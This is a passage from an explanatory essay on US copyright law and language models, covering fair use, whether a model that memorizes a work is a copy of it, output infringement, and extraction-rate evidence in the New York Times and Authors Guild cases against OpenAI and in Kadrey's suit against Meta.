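US copyright law protects an author's expression but not the facts or ideas in a work. Someone who copies protected expression without permission can defend the copying as fair use. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which gives the company's side of a case discussed below, lists four factors that courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken relative to the whole work, and the effect on the original's market. When courts consider the purpose, they ask whether the use is transformative, or roughly, whether it does something new with the work instead of replacing it.

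Liang and colleagues give the example of *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a ComicMix book that put Star Trek into the style of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the book was not fair use. The judges held that it was not a parody, because it borrowed from Dr. Seuss without commenting on his work, and that all four fair-use factors weighed against ComicMix. HELM's scores would have missed most of this copying, because the verses were largely new and much of the court's comparison concerned the illustrations.

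Verbatim copying on a huge scale can also be lawful. Google scanned millions of whole books for a search engine that displays short snippets from them, and in 2015 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled that this was fair use.

### Copied kernel code

The GPL lets anyone copy the Linux kernel, so a programmer who gets a kernel function from a model can use it privately without any obligations. Obligations begin when the programmer distributes a program that contains the function. If that program is a derivative work of the kernel, the programmer must release the whole program's source code under the GPL and keep the copyright notices. Someone who breaks these terms loses the license, and further copying is infringement unless a defense such as fair use applies.

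HELM's code scores can't measure legal risk, because it depends on what the user does with the output and which lines the model copied. A few lines that any competent programmer would write for the same job have little or no copyright protection, whereas the comments that HELM's code models reproduced are ordinary human prose. If a model outputs a GPL-licensed function without its notices, the programmer may also not know that the GPL applies.

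### Is the model itself a copy?

A court can find that an output infringes a novel's copyright without ruling on the model that produced it. But if the model is itself a copy of the novel, its developer made a copy by training it, and any company that downloads the model makes another. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that this would be true even if no user ever asked for the text, although fair use might still excuse the copying.

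Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model which has memorized a work is a copy of it. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", and they argue that the word "can" makes even a small probability of reproducing the work enough. In their thought experiment, a probabilistic jukebox that plays a certain song only once in a hundred tries still contains the recording.

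A language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including books that nobody had written when it was trained. If a model counted as a copy of any text it could possibly produce, every model would be a copy of every book. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence. Extraction studies that check for false alarms can supply that evidence. Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish the model from the settings used to run it. Making the software pick improbable tokens more often changes how much memorized text comes out, but not how much the model has memorized.

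In a 2026 article, Lemley and Cooper agree that extraction shows a work is encoded in the model in some form, but they predict that courts will find a copy only where someone can extract the work in a straightforward way. They consider this result the most likely under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

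The two positions give the same answer for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B, which produced nearly the whole book from its first few words. They could differ for a passage that only just passes the 0.1% threshold, or for *Beloved*, much of which the same model reproduced only when given 800-token prefixes. Typing in two pages of a novel to get the next few lines may not count as straightforward. Under a test based on ease of extraction, a model could also become a copy when someone discovers a better prompt, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

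Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, and found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. In London, the High Court held that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not an infringing copy of Getty Images's pictures. These rulings are weak evidence of a general rule either way, because the courts applied different national laws to different kinds of model, and first-instance rulings from Europe don't bind US judges or settle the law in their own countries.

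According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has yet confronted the question. US judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work simply because its developer trained it on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's parameters a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper object that it cites no case for this.

### Do the outputs infringe?

Under the usual US test, an output can infringe without matching the original word for word if it is substantially similar to the protected parts of the work. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the main copyright suits against OpenAI in New York, let the authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs proceed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels. One was a summary of *A Game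 of Thrones*, which would probably have scored near zero on HELM's measure of verbatim copying.

Facts make up more of a news article than of a novel. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, quotes an earlier ruling by Stein that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. A similarity score would not reflect this difference between fiction and news.

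The New York cases have also produced the best available evidence on how often users receive copied text. They began as separate suits, including one by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and one by the New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft that December (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). A dozen were combined before Judge Stein in April 2025. OpenAI says the Times got the copied articles in its exhibit by manipulating prompts to force the model to regurgitate them.

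OpenAI's September brief summarizes tests by both sides' experts on the news articles:

| Test | Who ran it | Size | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of users' real chats | OpenAI's expert | 20 million chats | 24 verbatim copies |
| Prompts about randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's expert | 710 articles, over 68,000 outputs | No copies |
| Prompts designed to force copying | OpenAI's expert | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of an article's text, on average |
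| Prompts designed to force copying | Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Some text from under 2.6% of the articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

The first result is a rate of 0.00012%, or about one chat in 830,000. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated the figure in an October brief. OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, and that the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words. For books, MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) quotes a maximum of 0.00007% of chats, which typically contained a few dozen copied words.

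These rates are good evidence that copying is rare in ordinary use, but they are calculated over every chat in the sample, and most chats presumably have nothing to do with the news. Copying could be far more common when users ask for an article. Even a rate of 0.00012% would produce about 12,000 copies in ten billion chats.

The forced tests are also easy to misread. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6% of them is 156,000. An average of 4.4% is 44 words of a 1,000-word article, but the model could have copied some articles at length and only a phrase from many others. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book's text that the plaintiffs' experts recovered in the Google Books case. That comparison may help OpenAI on articles close to the average, but it has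 little bearing on the long passages in the Times's exhibit.

### The publishers' answer

In a July motion for sanctions, filed before OpenAI's September brief, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million chats for any purpose (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and replaced about 10% of the chats chosen for the sample. The publishers had originally asked for 120 million chats.

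They also argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. Those chats matter to the lawsuit but not to a measurement of memorization, because text copied from a page that ChatGPT has just fetched doesn't have to be in the model's parameters.

The replacements alone probably can't overturn the finding that copying is rare. If the missing 10%, or two million chats, had contained copying at 100 times the rate OpenAI reports, the full sample would have had about 260 copies instead of 24, which is still one chat in 76,000. The deleted chats are a more serious problem because they weren't a random selection. They include chats that users erased or had chosen not to save, and people trying to get around a paywall might do that more often than others. If the publishers' experts searched the same sample, their low rates don't resolve this problem.

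PPC Land reports that the publishers are holding back their output claims against OpenAI until the court decides the sanctions motion. For now, their main argument against the company doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT regurgitates their articles. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes their October brief, which argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles to train models, that this copying was not transformative, and that the companies must prove there was no market harm.

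All sides have asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. On November 6, 2026, he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), last updated on November 24, says the parties in the authors' case had filed their final briefs and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

### Should a court judge models by ordinary use?

One of the 56 briefs, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), deals directly with extraction research. It supports neither side but argues that courts should judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". In a blog post, *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag, a law professor at Emory University, accepts that models may memorize a large amount of text in total, since even 0.001% of trillions of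 tokens is a big number. But he considers this mostly irrelevant to fair use, which in his view depends on whether models ordinarily reproduce protected expression, not on what determined researchers can extract.

This is a strong argument about chat products, where an extraction rate after thousands of tailored prompts does little to show what readers get instead of a newspaper. Lemley and Cooper's analysis suggests the reply that if the model is a copy, making and distributing it already requires a defense, however rarely users see the text. Sag could answer that fair use is that defense, for the same reason it excuses the training. The dispute would then depend on whether a court treats the copy inside the model as part of a transformative process or as something the developer has to justify separately.

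What counts as realistic also depends on how people access the model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for old articles, so the chat logs reflect both the model and its safeguards. People can run an open-weight model themselves without a company's filters, so a low rate of copying in one company's chat product would be poor evidence of what others can do with the same model.

In an earlier study, *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller and colleagues (2024) prompted instruction-tuned models as an end user might and counted a copied passage as potentially infringing if it exceeded 160 characters. They took that limit from a German law on online platforms, which presumes that short extracts in users' uploads are lawful under certain conditions. They also compared copyrighted books with public-domain ones to see whether a model withheld only the copyrighted text. They found large differences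 between the models of the time.

A fixed limit makes results comparable and is easier to interpret than HELM's averages. But the German rule covers which uploads platforms shouldn't block automatically, and does not define infringement by a language model. A 29-word passage is roughly 170 characters, so even the shorter of OpenAI's two longest copies would probably exceed the limit. US courts do not use a fixed number of characters to decide infringement.

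### Evidence for one work and one model

A copyright owner must show that someone copied their particular work. Neither an average over many books nor a high score for someone else's book can show this. The publishers in New York therefore try to prove copying in the training data article by article. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group seek immediate judgment only for articles where OpenAI's version contains 80% of the original's three-word sequences and shares at least one 16-word sequence with it. They leave the rest to a jury.

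Richard Kadrey's suit against Meta shows how much the choice of work matters. Extraction tests on Llama 3.1 70B recovered almost nothing of his novel *Sandman Slim* but much more of the first Harry Potter book. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claims. The record before him showed that even prompts designed to extract text got no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The Harry Potter result would not have helped Kadrey prove that Meta's model contained his novel. It would be far more useful to J.K. Rowling, but only in a claim about Llama 3.1 70B, because Llama 1 65B had memorized much less of her book.
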